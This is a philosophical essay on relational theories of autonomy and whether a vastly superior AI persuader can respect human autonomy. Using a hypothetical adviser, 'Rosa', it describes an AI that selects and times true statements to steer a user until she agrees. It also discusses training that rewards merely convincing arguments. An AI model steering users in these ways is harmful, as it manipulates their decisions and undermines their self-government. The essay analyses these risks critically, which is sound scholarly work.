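# Relational autonomy and whether a vastly superior persuader can respect human autonomy

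## Autonomy and what makes an account of it relational

Autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. She lacks autonomy to the extent that something else controls her life, such as another person's will, an addiction or a belief that somebody planted in her. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "rule", and *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* (Lee, 2023) traces it to the self-governing city states of ancient Greece.

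Relational accounts of autonomy hold that autonomous people are largely shaped by others and continue to depend on them. Feminist philosophers have developed most of these accounts since the 1980s, with husbands, parents, doctors and employers in mind. The accounts now bear on the newer question of whether an AI far better than any human at changing people's minds could influence people and still respect their autonomy.

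The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes moral, political and personal autonomy. Moral autonomy is the capacity to give oneself the moral law, political autonomy is having one's decisions respected in a political setting, and personal autonomy is deciding for oneself how to live, whether or not morality is involved. Relational theorists write about personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom. On its account, freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. If a hypnotist had implanted all of her desires, she might be completely free to act on them and still lack autonomy.

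Much therefore depends on which influences amount to rule by someone else. Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving her considerations that she can weigh for herself. Manipulation changes it by bypassing that weighing or exploiting its weaknesses. Coercion changes her options rather than her mind, typically by attaching a threat to the one she would have chosen. The borders between these are rough, and philosophers dispute them. The usual list of influences that undermine a person's own decisions, as Lee gives it, consists of brainwashing, indoctrination, misinformation, blackmail, coercive threats and compulsion. Ordinary persuasion is not on the list, and hardly anyone would want it there, because a woman who changes her mind on hearing a good argument has governed herself about as well as people ever do. Persuasion so skilled that almost nobody could resist it is a harder case, which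 the list was not designed to address.

### The self-sufficient ideal and its critics

Immanuel Kant gave the idea of autonomy its modern importance. In his moral philosophy, the will is autonomous when it is a law to itself, meaning that a rational being works out the moral law by its own reason and obeys it as its author. A will that takes its principles from anywhere else is heteronomous. For Kant, this includes principles taken from the commands of rulers and pastors, but also from the person's own feelings, inclinations and habits, and from whatever circumstances make her the particular person she is.

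Natalie Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, finds a modern parallel in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own social status, natural abilities or ideas of a good life. Because they don't know these particulars, they can't be swayed by them, and their principles count as the work of a "pure" self.

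Feminist critics called this self "atomistic", meaning that it stands apart from the relationships in which actual people live. It is associated with the idea that autonomous people are, and ought to be, self-sufficient. In a 1989 article, the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky described the heroes of the tradition as "self-made and self-making men". Paul Gauguin is a good example. He left his family and his work as a stockbroker to look for artistic subjects in the south of France, Martinique and Tahiti, and later generations have admired him for it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who brought him into this debate, pointed out how little he was condemned. Lee compares him with Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who also leaves her family and whose husband tells her that she is before all else a wife and a mother.

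The first complaint is that the ideal burdens women more than men. The second is that it does not accurately describe even the men, since Gauguin's travels depended on support from the family he left. The second complaint extends to everyone, because nobody invents the language she reasons in or begins life by choosing her values. Annette Baier called human beings "second persons", heirs to the people who formed and cared for them.

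This critique is only partly fair to Kant and Rawls. Kant was describing what it is to will morally, not recommending a solitary life. Rawls's ignorant choosers are a device for testing principles of justice, not a model of how to live. Lee, though sympathetic to the critics, grants that no theory of autonomy seriously denies that people are social beings. The critique is stronger against an ideal of character and the habit of reading that ideal into the word "autonomy". Baumann (2008) points out that many early attacks on autonomy began by identifying autonomous agents with self-sufficient rational choosers. Without that identification, the attacks no longer apply to autonomy itself.

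Some feminists wanted to abandon the idea of autonomy, as Veltman and Piper (2014) recall in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*. Most of those who kept working on it revised the concept instead, partly for practical reasons. People take an autonomous person's decisions seriously and hesitate to override them, so calling autonomy a male value reserves that standing for men. Another reason to keep the concept is that oppression can stunt people's judgment and shrink their sense of what they might do, as well as make them poor or unhappy. It is hard to say what is wrong with those effects on judgment and sense of possibility without some notion of a person directing her own life.

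Nedelsky made the positive case. She wrote that if one asks what enables people to become autonomous, "the answer is not isolation, but relationships", and she named parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar edited the collection *Relational Autonomy*, which sorted the feminist objections into five groups and tried to revise the concept of autonomy to withstand them. In this literature, "relational" can mean simply that a person may be autonomous while valuing and depending on her family. It usually also carries the stronger claim that society and history form people all the way through, by class and race as much as by their parents.

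Relational theorists still treat autonomy as a property of individuals, and they hold that individuals' rights, welfare and autonomy matter and limit what a community may demand. They also do not regard all relationships as good. A woman may learn to trust her judgment through a marriage or learn to give it up, and much of the theory aims to distinguish these cases.

### Two distinctions

Relational theorists agree that relationships matter to autonomy but disagree about how. On a causally relational account, relationships help or harm the capacities that make a person autonomous but are not part of what autonomy is. For example, a teacher who gets a pupil into the habit of questioning what she reads helps make her autonomous, and the pupil remains autonomous after the teacher dies. On a constitutively relational account, some social or interpersonal condition is part of the definition of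 autonomy, so a feudal serf lacks autonomy because his lord controls the routine business of his life, no matter how clearly the serf thinks or how content he is.

If relationships are only causes of autonomy, then anyone who says that a persuader has taken away a woman's autonomy must find the damage in her, such as a skill she has lost or a question she no longer thinks to ask. If a relationship can be part of autonomy itself, the problem might lie in how the two parties stand to each other, even if nothing is wrong with her thinking. Philosophers have not settled which view is right. In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) was still answering the charges that constitutive accounts invite paternalism and imply that many people are much less autonomous than anyone supposes.

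The other distinction concerns values, and the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife illustrates it. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is also quite happy about it, which raises the question of whether her deference is autonomous.

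On a procedural account, whether the Deferential Wife's preference is autonomous depends on how she formed it or reflected on it, whatever its content. If she has thought her deference over and endorses it, it is autonomous. A substantive account builds values into the conditions for autonomy. Strong versions rule out some preferences because of their content, so a preference for servility cannot be autonomous, however long she has reflected on it. Weak versions let her prefer anything but require her to have certain attitudes to herself, such as self-respect, so we would have to find out whether she has them.

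An advantage of procedural theories is that they keep ruling oneself distinct from ruling oneself well, and they need not treat women who accept traditional lives as dupes. Substantive theories can explain why many readers feel that something has gone wrong with the Deferential Wife, even though she may pass procedural tests. Serene Khader and McGill have suggested that the two sides are partly talking past each other, since many substantive theorists want the conception that best expresses the need for liberation, while proceduralists want one that fits everybody's considered judgments, including those of the oppressed. This is probably true to some extent, but it does not settle whether the wife is autonomous.

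Stoljar's encyclopedia entry shows that the distinction between procedural and substantive accounts cuts across the distinction between causal and constitutive ones. Procedural accounts are often causal, and substantive accounts are often constitutive. Friedman and Diana Meyers, for example, defend procedural accounts on which upbringing and company strengthen or weaken a person's powers of reflection but are not part of the definition of autonomy. Strong substantive accounts are constitutive because they require a preference to fit moral facts outside the person's psychology. But Andrea Westlund's account is constitutive even though it places no limits on what a person may value, because it defines autonomy by a readiness to answer to other people. A weakly substantive account can also be causal, if it requires self-respect but holds that other people only strengthen or weaken that self-respect.

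### Mackenzie's three dimensions

In "Three Dimensions of Autonomy", a chapter of Veltman and Piper's volume, Mackenzie explains why she thinks nobody has won this argument. Philosophers have treated autonomy as a concept like gold or water, with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and have then offered counterexamples to one another's conditions. She proposes that autonomy has three dimensions, which are distinct but affect one another causally. A person can have more or less of each.

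*Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do in one's life. Its conditions lie outside the person, in her society. Mackenzie's freedom conditions include political liberties, such as freedom of thought, association and religion, and personal ones, such as freedom of movement and freedom from coercion, manipulation, exploitation and violence. For the opportunity conditions, which concern the options actually open to a person, Mackenzie draws on two sources. One is Joseph Raz, who holds that an autonomous life needs an adequate range of significant options, such as a profession, parenthood or a religious community. The other is the "capabilities" approach to justice, which measures how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. On Mackenzie's reading, relational theorists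 put opportunity first and value freedoms for the opportunities they open. This dimension corresponds to accounts that make autonomy depend on a person's circumstances, above all Marina Oshana's, which requires that a person hold real power over the direction of her life.

*Self-governance* is having the skills and capacities to make choices that express, or fit with, one's "practical identity", by which Mackenzie means a person's sense of who she is and what she is committed to, as it has developed over time. Most philosophers have used "autonomy" to mean self-governance, which has a competence condition and an authenticity condition. Competence includes understanding, critical reflection and self-control. Relational theorists add the abilities to read one's own emotions, to imagine oneself living differently, and to come to know oneself by talking with other people, since introspection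 is unreliable. Authenticity is what makes a motive the person's own. Mackenzie favours John Christman's version, on which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. Accounts of self-governance include procedural accounts, such as those of Friedman, Meyers and Christman, and accounts that base autonomy on the ability to recognise and respond to reasons or norms.

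*Self-authorization*, the least familiar of the dimensions, is regarding oneself as having the authority to determine one's own reasons and define one's own values. Mackenzie attaches three conditions to it. The person must see herself as able to answer to others for her reasons. She must have appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. Other people must also recognise her as an autonomous agent, because such attitudes seldom last long without support. An employee whose boss and colleagues abuse her every day may find it very hard to keep believing that her judgment counts. Paul Benson and Westlund have written on answerability, Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod on self-trust, and Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth on recognition.

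Separating these dimensions explains why intuitions about the hard cases conflict. A person who holds firmly to her own commitments under crushing oppression is self-governing but has very little self-determination. Another may have every liberty and opportunity a society can provide and still not regard her own opinion as worth consulting. Philosophers disagree about whether either person is autonomous overall, and on Mackenzie's view they disagree because the question is a bad one. The dimensions also affect each other. People with few options often stop wanting what they cannot have, a process philosophers call adaptive preference formation, and in such cases a lack of opportunity has changed the self that was supposed to govern.

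Mackenzie calls her scheme a map. It shows where each dispute belongs, such as whether authenticity means endorsement or the absence of alienation, or which liberties self-determination requires, but it does not settle them. She answers the objection that a single idea must underlie all three dimensions by saying that social concepts are often not that neat. She answers the opposite objection, that the word "autonomy" could then be dropped, by pointing to its role in medicine, law and politics. Both replies are reasonable. But she gives no general rule for cases in which a person gains on one dimension and loses on another, though she says that different settings call for different thresholds. Democratic citizenship may require wide opportunities and very little proof of self-governance, whereas a doctor seeking consent should look harder at whether the patient understands the decision and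 can give reasons for it.

Mackenzie refers to "appropriate" self-trust but sets aside the question of how to distinguish it from misplaced self-trust. That question becomes hard to avoid when the other party to a conversation has better judgment, or can make it seem so. Marway (2023), in *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy*, doubts that multidimensional accounts, including a later one by Suzy Killmister with four dimensions, can serve women in the global south without amendment.

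The largest gap in Mackenzie's account, for present purposes, concerns persuasion. Mackenzie lists manipulation alongside coercion among the things a self-determining person must be free from, but does not list persuasion, which has no obvious place in the account. A gifted persuader might leave all of a woman's options open, improve her grasp of the facts, and, by winning every argument, gradually convince her that her own judgment is not worth having. She would gain competence but lose self-authorization, and Mackenzie does not say which should count for more.

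### Single choices, whole lives and degrees

Local autonomy is autonomy in a particular decision, while global autonomy is the lasting condition of a person who directs her life as a whole. Addicted smokers are the stock example of people who have global autonomy but lack local autonomy, since they control most of their lives but not their smoking. Conversely, a man whose addiction has wrecked his life may still be able to accept or refuse a particular medical treatment autonomously. Mackenzie, like Meyers before her, adds a "programmatic" level between the two, which covers a whole domain such as work, money or family. A woman may be autonomous at work, for example, but subject to someone else's will at home. Meyers thought that a girl brought up to regard marriage and motherhood as her only serious prospects might reason very well about each decision as it arose and yet never really decide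 what sort of life to have.

Theorists differ over whether local or global autonomy comes first. Bioethicists usually focus on local autonomy, because a patient consents to one procedure at one time, while Oshana's account is global. The choice of level affects how we assess a persuader. Local tests can assess a single conversation that changes someone's mind about one question. But if someone takes advice from the same source for ten years, each decision might pass every local test even though the person lacks global autonomy.

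Autonomy also comes in degrees, since people vary in their skills of reflection, their options and their self-trust. Recognizing this makes the theories more realistic, but it raises the difficult question of where to set the threshold for being autonomous. Responsibility for one's actions, an equal political voice and protection from paternalism all depend on being above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy addresses this by distinguishing basic autonomy, the minimal status of an independent person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must imply that most adults have it, unless they have a debilitating illness or live in oppressive conditions. An account therefore fails if it requires so much independence that the everyday influence of friends, newspapers and salesmen would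 disqualify most people.

That requirement is easy enough to meet when influence comes from other people, whose powers of persuasion are similar to one's own. It is less clear whether it can be met under a persuasive asymmetry, a large gap between two parties in their ability to change each other's minds. Some people conclude that a persuader with a vast advantage negates a person's autonomy simply by persuading her, and must therefore abstain. Relational theorists can reply that there never was an uninfluenced self to protect, and that people only come to govern themselves through the influence of others. This reply may remove the worry about a far superior persuader, or it may only shift the worry from influence itself to whether people can still answer for what they believe, how much they have come to depend on the persuader, and what power the persuader has over them.

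## The argument that a vastly superior persuader must abstain

The abstention argument concludes that an AI with a vast advantage in persuasion must not use it on people, even for their own good. Various writers have published parts of it, but a complete version needs some steps that usually go unstated:

1. Some AI systems are, or will become, vastly better than any human at changing people's minds.
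2. When a persuader uses an advantage that large on a person, she does not govern herself in reaching the conclusion.
3. It is wrong to influence people in ways that take away their self-government.
4. An AI with this advantage cannot persuade anyone without using it.
5. No benefit of persuading people is great enough to justify the wrong.
6. Therefore the AI must abstain from persuading people.

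The prediction in premise 1 is widely held. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, in a post quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, expects AI to far exceed human persuasive abilities within our lifetimes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans by text, though a system can do that and still be far from irresistible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the gap in persuasive ability to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. The comparison may assume too much, because children lack experience and judgment as well as debating skill, whereas an adult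 who loses every argument can still walk away, or say that she can't find the mistake but doesn't believe the argument.

Premise 3 is much older than AI. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) finds versions of it in John Stuart Mill and Joel Feinberg, but treats interference with autonomy as only a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless something weightier justifies it. The argument therefore needs premise 5, which was added to complete the reasoning.

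Premise 4 is also an addition, and it is doubtful. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a superintelligent AI that argues the way a good professor teaches Kant to undergraduates. The professor could easily out-argue the students but accepts that one of them may be right, and presents both sides fairly. Schwitzgebel would also bring other superintelligent systems with different views into the conversation. If an AI can behave like this, it can hold back its advantage without staying silent. A defender of abstention would answer that someone still has to choose the two sides and how to word them, and that a vastly superior persuader can't help being good at that too.

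The conclusion appears in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow written rules for their behaviour. In an example answer labelled "Good", AI systems provide relevant information "rather than attempting to persuade or influence behavior", out of respect for human agency. The example does not explain why persuasion as such would be disrespectful. Premise 2 is meant to explain this, and there are three quite different reasons for believing it.

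### Rosa and her adviser

Rosa is deciding whether to leave paid work to care for her father. She has an AI adviser that is vastly more persuasive than anyone she knows, and it judges that she should stay in work.

In variant A, the adviser gives Rosa its reasons only once. In variant B, it chooses which considerations to raise and when, over several weeks, until she agrees. For example, it brings up her pension just after she has looked at her bank balance, and her prospects of promotion at the end of a good day in the office. In variant C, Rosa gets into the habit of consulting the adviser before every serious decision, including this one. In all three variants, she stays in work and everything the adviser tells her is true.

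### Independence, control and status

In the independence version of the argument, Rosa governs herself only if she decides without outside influence. By that standard, even variant A is wrong, but so is a conversation with her sister. The adviser's skill is also irrelevant, since a clumsy persuader influences people too. If the adviser stayed silent, Rosa's father and employer would still influence her, and relational theorists add that other people shaped the self that is now deciding. This is the weakest version of the argument, though it probably gives the others some of their appeal.

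In the control version of the argument, the problem is the adviser's ability to bring about whatever conclusion it aims at. If the adviser had aimed to get Rosa to leave work, she would have left. Her sister has no such ability, so the size of the adviser's advantage matters in this version. Rosa still weighs the considerations, but her weighing no longer affects the result, much as a spectator's choosing doesn't affect which card he takes when a conjuror forces one on him.

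However, it matters whether the adviser uses this ability or merely has it. The adviser might have been able to talk Rosa into leaving work with a month of effort. But that doesn't mean it controlled her in variant A, if she agreed because the reasons were good and would have rejected bad ones. Variant B looks much more like control, because the adviser keeps adjusting what it tells her until she gives the answer it is aiming for.

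On the status version, the gap in power is itself incompatible with self-government, however kindly the stronger party behaves, because Rosa's decisions stand only if the adviser lets them. Philip Pettit develops this idea in his theory of domination, and Robert Sparrow applies it to AI. This version fits badly with abstention, because an adviser that could talk Rosa into anything still has that power when it says nothing. If that power is the problem, the remedy is for somebody other than the adviser to limit it.

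### Armstrong's any-belief condition

A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, makes the control version more exact. In his February 2017 post *Hacking humans*, Stuart Armstrong distinguished three things that people mean by an AI "hacking" a human. The AI may get a person to do a particular thing, change what she values, or overwhelm her independence so completely that she becomes a weak extension of the AI.

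A commenter, Dagon, asked whether an AI would differ much from a charismatic human. Armstrong replied that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a calm twenty-minute chat, distrust speeches that whip up a crowd, and call it brainwashing to keep somebody awake for twenty days while repeating one message. He worried that an AI might get the same results as brainwashing through a calm chat. Dagon doubted that effectiveness could be the whole objection and suspected that an unstated idea of human agency lay behind it. Armstrong agreed, but thought effectiveness was part of the objection.

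Dagon pressed Armstrong on when such influence is bad, and Armstrong offered a formal test for any condition, C, under which an AI talks to people. If the AI could use conversations under C to make anybody believe anything, then C does too little to limit its power, and the beliefs people form probably won't depend on what is true. He added that C might also fail in other ways, so an AI without this much power is not necessarily safe.

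Condition C can be any restriction that people hope will make persuasion safe. Suppose that Rosa's adviser may use only true statements, in writing, for twenty minutes a day. If it could still convince her just as easily that she should stay in work or that she should leave, the restriction has not protected her, because what she ends up believing depends on the adviser's aim.

No known system comes close to being able to convince any given person of any given claim. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that persuasion can succeed even when the claim is false.

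### When persuasion is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes Armstrong's point about truth precise. Let H be the claim that Rosa would do better to stay in work, and let E be the event that the adviser persuades her of H. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is Rosa's prior, the probability she gave the claim beforehand, and P(H | E) is the probability she should give it on learning that the adviser has persuaded her. Suppose her prior is 50%. If the adviser succeeds 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the formula gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.475), or 50%, the same as her prior. If a second adviser succeeds 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, the formula gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The first adviser is the better persuader, but its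 success is no evidence for the claim, because it would have succeeded just as often if the claim were false.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He decided that in fields where false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore the arguments and keep his prior. This protects people from being talked into things, but Alexander admits that those who never learn to ignore arguments are also the ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the problem to everybody. If highly persuasive but unreliable AI arguments are everywhere, people lose some of their warrant for any belief they formed through argument,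 even if the belief is true.

The calculation assumes that Rosa's only evidence is that she was persuaded. Often she will have more, because she can check the adviser's pension figures or ask what it has left out. The adviser's choice of side may also be evidence. Suppose that it persuades her 95% of the time whichever side it takes, but takes the true side 90% of the time. It then persuades her of H 85.5% of the time if H is true and 9.5% of the time if H is false, so its success should raise her confidence in H from 50% to 90%. But learning which side it was on would have been enough to raise her confidence to 90%, so the arguments themselves added nothing.

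### Why losing track of the truth is not the same as losing autonomy

An adviser of that last kind would make Rosa's beliefs fairly accurate, but her own judgment would contribute nothing to them. Conversely, Rosa might study misleading evidence by herself, think it over carefully and get the wrong answer, and most people would say that she had governed herself and made a mistake. So Armstrong's condition does not show, without another premise, that a persuader has taken away anyone's autonomy.

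The same confusion can arise over an AI that means well but is mistaken. This danger is greatest in moral philosophy, because there is no clean way to check the answers. A developer who wanted an AI to be good at moral philosophy might ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments, but this would train the AI to produce arguments that philosophers find persuasive, which needn't be correct. The AI could then, in good faith, lead people into a badly mistaken ethics, and they might make permanent choices based on it. Developers could try penalising an AI whenever it convinces people of something provably false, but that might teach it restraint about arithmetic and not about ethics, where claims are hard to prove.

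This is a good reason for a super-persuasive AI to hold back on moral questions, but it applies only because the AI might be wrong. An objection based on autonomy would remain even if the AI were certain to be right. Someone who thinks that the adviser in variant B has taken over Rosa's decision will still think so even if staying in work is best for her.

A claim about what autonomy requires would connect the two failures. One candidate is that a person governs herself only if her conclusion responds to reasons as she weighs them, so that she would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. An adviser that uses Armstrong's any-belief power breaks this connection. Rosa would have stayed even if the case for leaving work had been much stronger, because the adviser was aiming to make her stay. Another candidate, which Mitchell and Douglas mention, is that acting autonomously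 requires a more or less accurate picture of one's situation. False beliefs would then directly threaten autonomy, but so would honest mistakes, including those that nobody else contributed to. The responsiveness requirement suits the control version better, since it explains why it matters that somebody else settled the result.

### How true reasons can wrong a person

A natural compromise would be to let the adviser persuade Rosa only by rational means. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define rational persuasion as persuasion that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, which distinguishes it from manipulation. They note that bioethicists have usually regarded rational persuasion as always permissible because it appeals to people's capacity for reason. They also distinguish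 harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process, which a person can suffer even when the outcome is good. They warn that long exchanges allow an AI to persuade in steps too small to notice.

Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be morally wrong. On their account, one person rationally persuades another if he brings her to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving her reasons for it, she adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and he intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that really count in favour of the attitude, and he must state them openly. Lies, threats, bribes and subliminal images therefore don't qualify. They list five features that plausibly make influence wrong: it interferes with autonomy, induces a mistake, treats someone as less than a moral or rational equal, causes harm, or comes from someone who lacks the standing to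 offer it. They argue that rational persuasion can have any of these features.

Mitchell and Douglas take an example from Claudia Mills, in which a politician tells conservative blue-collar voters about his plans for jobs but not about his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support but not about his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills thought this acceptable, since nobody can cover every issue at every rally. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he is choosing his topics to win votes, so he misleads both audiences and uses them. In another of their cases, Daphne knows that a shop is shut but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him only truths, such as the shop's usual hours and that it is a weekday, and he reasonably concludes that it is open.

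Mitchell and Douglas's case about standing concerns Bertha, who is unexpectedly pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent reasons for one option and offers them without being asked. Drawing on George Tsai, Mitchell and Douglas argue that advice given before Bertha has had time to think can interfere with her own reasoning and can imply that she wouldn't have managed it alone. Advice given after she has decided may be worse, because it implies that she has chosen badly and may lead her to doubt her ability to make such decisions.

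The adviser in variant B resembles the politician, since it picks true considerations for their effect on Rosa. Whether it also misleads her depends on what it omits. If it never mentions what the time with her father might mean to her, she may assume there was little to mention. If its timing works by catching her when she is tired, her tiredness is part of what persuades her, and the process is no longer purely rational. Variant A is harder to fault, at least if Rosa asked for the adviser's opinion. If she had not asked, and had learned only that morning that her father was ill, even a single statement of good reasons might come too soon.

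None of this establishes a general duty to abstain. The wrongs are *pro tanto*, most of them are not losses of autonomy, and a gap in skill is not one of them. Alice may be no better at arguing than Bertha. Greater skill makes these wrongs easier to commit and harder to detect, but it could also help a conscientious adviser avoid them, because an adviser that can predict how Rosa will take a fact can also predict when that fact will mislead her.

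### What the adviser would have to stop doing

An adviser that must abstain from all persuasion may still inform. Mitchell and Douglas count speech as persuasion only when the speaker is trying to change the listener's mind, so the adviser could describe Rosa's pension and the available care allowances without that aim. But the lack of intent does little to protect Rosa when the adviser can foresee the effect of every sentence. If it knows that she will stay in work if it mentions the pension first, and leave if it mentions her father first, either order will influence her decision. A ban strict enough to prevent this would stop the adviser from telling her anything relevant, which is a serious loss for someone with a hard decision to make and plenty of less scrupulous people ready to advise her.

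A narrower duty would cover only optimized persuasion, in which the adviser chooses what to say, and when, by its predicted effect on whether Rosa will agree. This rules out variant B and permits variant A, and it is the duty that the control version best supports. But optimization can happen before the conversation begins. If developers trained the adviser by rewarding answers that people found convincing, that training may have shaped the wording of its one plain statement in variant A, even though nobody planned a campaign aimed at Rosa.

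The duty might instead cover persuasion on contested values. The adviser could then argue about pensions but not about whether a daughter's duty to her father outweighs her career. There is a good case for this, because errors about values are hard to detect and one adviser may talk to millions of people. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna fears above all that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments a society uses to discuss important issues. But the facts and values in Rosa's decision are hard to separate. Whether she would regret leaving work is partly a factual question, and an adviser that treats her future income as more relevant than her father's loneliness has already taken a position on what matters.

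In variant C, the adviser could obey any of these rules. It could answer every question neutrally and never try to change Rosa's mind, and she might still become unable to make a serious decision without it.

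## Whether social shaping is like steering by one persuader

Relational theorists answer the abstention argument by starting from childhood, when other people give a person her language and her first values. In *Cartesian persons*, Baier (1981) chose the phrase "second persons" partly because adults address a child as "you" long before she can call herself "I". The child learns to think and answer for herself because adults talk to her as if she already could.

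Nedelsky's claim that relationships make people autonomous also helps explain how influence can equip someone to resist influence. Choi, in *Relational Autonomy and Liberalism in the Era of Globalization*, reports Nedelsky's later definition of autonomy as a capacity to interact creatively with the relationships that shape us, remaking both them and ourselves. A girl who learns to argue at her father's dinner table may later use that skill to persuade him to give up his authority over her. If he had influenced her less, she might have been less able to resist him.

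### Why nobody makes herself from nothing

Even an adult who steps back from her upbringing to choose her values afresh needs a standard to choose them by. If she chose that standard too, she needed an earlier standard for that choice, and so on. Because she has lived for a finite time, this series of choices must begin with something she did not choose.

Joel Feinberg argued that education has to begin with adults instilling some habit of rational reflection in a child, because nobody can create that habit out of nothing. Only then can she take any part in directing her own growth, and her part increases gradually. He thought the regress looked like a paradox only to people who assumed that a self must be complete before it can determine anything.

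Robert Noggle's chapter *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) draws on the political metaphor in the word "autonomy". A state can lose its self-government to a usurper at home as well as to a foreign conqueror. Likewise, a person can lose control to a phobia, an addiction or kleptomania, which arise inside her head but still feel alien to her. So whether a motive is her own is a different question from whether it came from inside her, and a love of music that she got from her mother may be as much her own as anything is.

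Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, tries to save more of the idea that people make themselves by answering a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was. If they don't, the change happens to her and she is not its author. Callard answers that the earlier values can depend on the later ones, as when someone learning to appreciate music acts for the sake of values she does not fully have yet. This may well describe how people acquire new values, but the learner still needs something to begin from, and usually a teacher, so it doesn't give her a starting point free of other people's influence.

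The embeddedness argument puts these facts to work:

1. If influence as such negated autonomy, anybody whose values and judgment other people had influenced would lack autonomy.
2. Other people have influenced everybody's values and judgment.
3. Some people are autonomous.
4. Therefore influence as such does not negate autonomy.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is hard to doubt. Some sceptics about free will would deny the third premise, but a defender of abstention can't, because a persuader can't take away autonomy that nobody has. This defeats the independence version of the abstention argument, which counted any outside influence as a loss of self-government.

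The conclusion is not enough to defend any particular influence. Everybody alive has eaten food from other people, so such food is not inherently poisonous, but that is no reason to trust a particular meal. The conclusion also doesn't cover every amount of influence, since the amount everybody has undergone may be harmless when a much larger amount is not.

The argument is also limited because much of the influence it relies on came before the person had any views to override. A father who teaches a two-year-old to enjoy books isn't overriding a considered opinion, but an adviser who talks a woman out of a career she has thought about for ten years is. She needed other people to become someone with opinions, but that doesn't determine what they may do to those opinions afterwards.

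### What a socially constituted self leaves open

Some relational theorists argue that if relationships make up the self, they must also be part of the definition of autonomy. Christman (2004), in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, resists this step by separating what a self is from what autonomy requires. Suppose two sisters grow up in the same strict church and are shaped by it equally deeply, but one has examined its teaching and holds to it, while the other cannot imagine examining it. If only the first is autonomous, the social constitution of their selves can't explain the difference. Christman's explanation is a person's attitude to her own history, which is one of several candidates.

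He also has a political reason for keeping social conditions out of the definition of autonomy. Liberal democracy treats citizens as autonomous people who can agree on fair terms of cooperation. As Choi reports the argument, if autonomy by definition required certain social relationships, citizens who rejected those relationships would not count as autonomous enough to take part. A theorist might reply that these citizens are oppressed regardless of how that affects their standing, and that the definition should reflect their oppression. But this reply needs a separate argument about what autonomy is for, which the premise that selves are social does not provide.

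That premise is also less clear than it sounds. Cohen (1999), in *Communitarianism, 'Social Constitution,' and Autonomy*, examines communitarian writers who hold that one can be a self only among other selves, and that a person cut off from others becomes a "wild animal". He finds this unclear. It might mean that a community made a person who she is, which remains true of a hermit after thirty years alone. Or it might mean that she would stop being a person if she left, which the hermit's case seems to disprove. The embeddedness argument depends only on the claim about origins. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, adds that people have too many conceptions of themselves, each relevant in a different setting, for any one to be their authentic core. So asking whether an influence reached that core won't help.

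The premise that people are socially embedded is also compatible with almost every theory of autonomy. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, notes that this includes even the theories of Harry Frankfurt and Alfred Mele, which leave out social conditions. The premise therefore cannot be used to choose between theories that disagree about a superior persuader.

### Many influences against one

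Defenders of abstention can therefore accept everything in the last few pages and reply that a persuader works differently from a society. Upbringing and culture come from many sources, pull in different directions and mostly aim at no particular decision. A girl's mother wants her to be a doctor, her friends want to leave town, her church tells her to serve others and her favourite novels are about painters. None of these was designed to settle which job she takes at thirty. A persuader, by contrast, chooses the result and works towards it, changing its approach when she resists.

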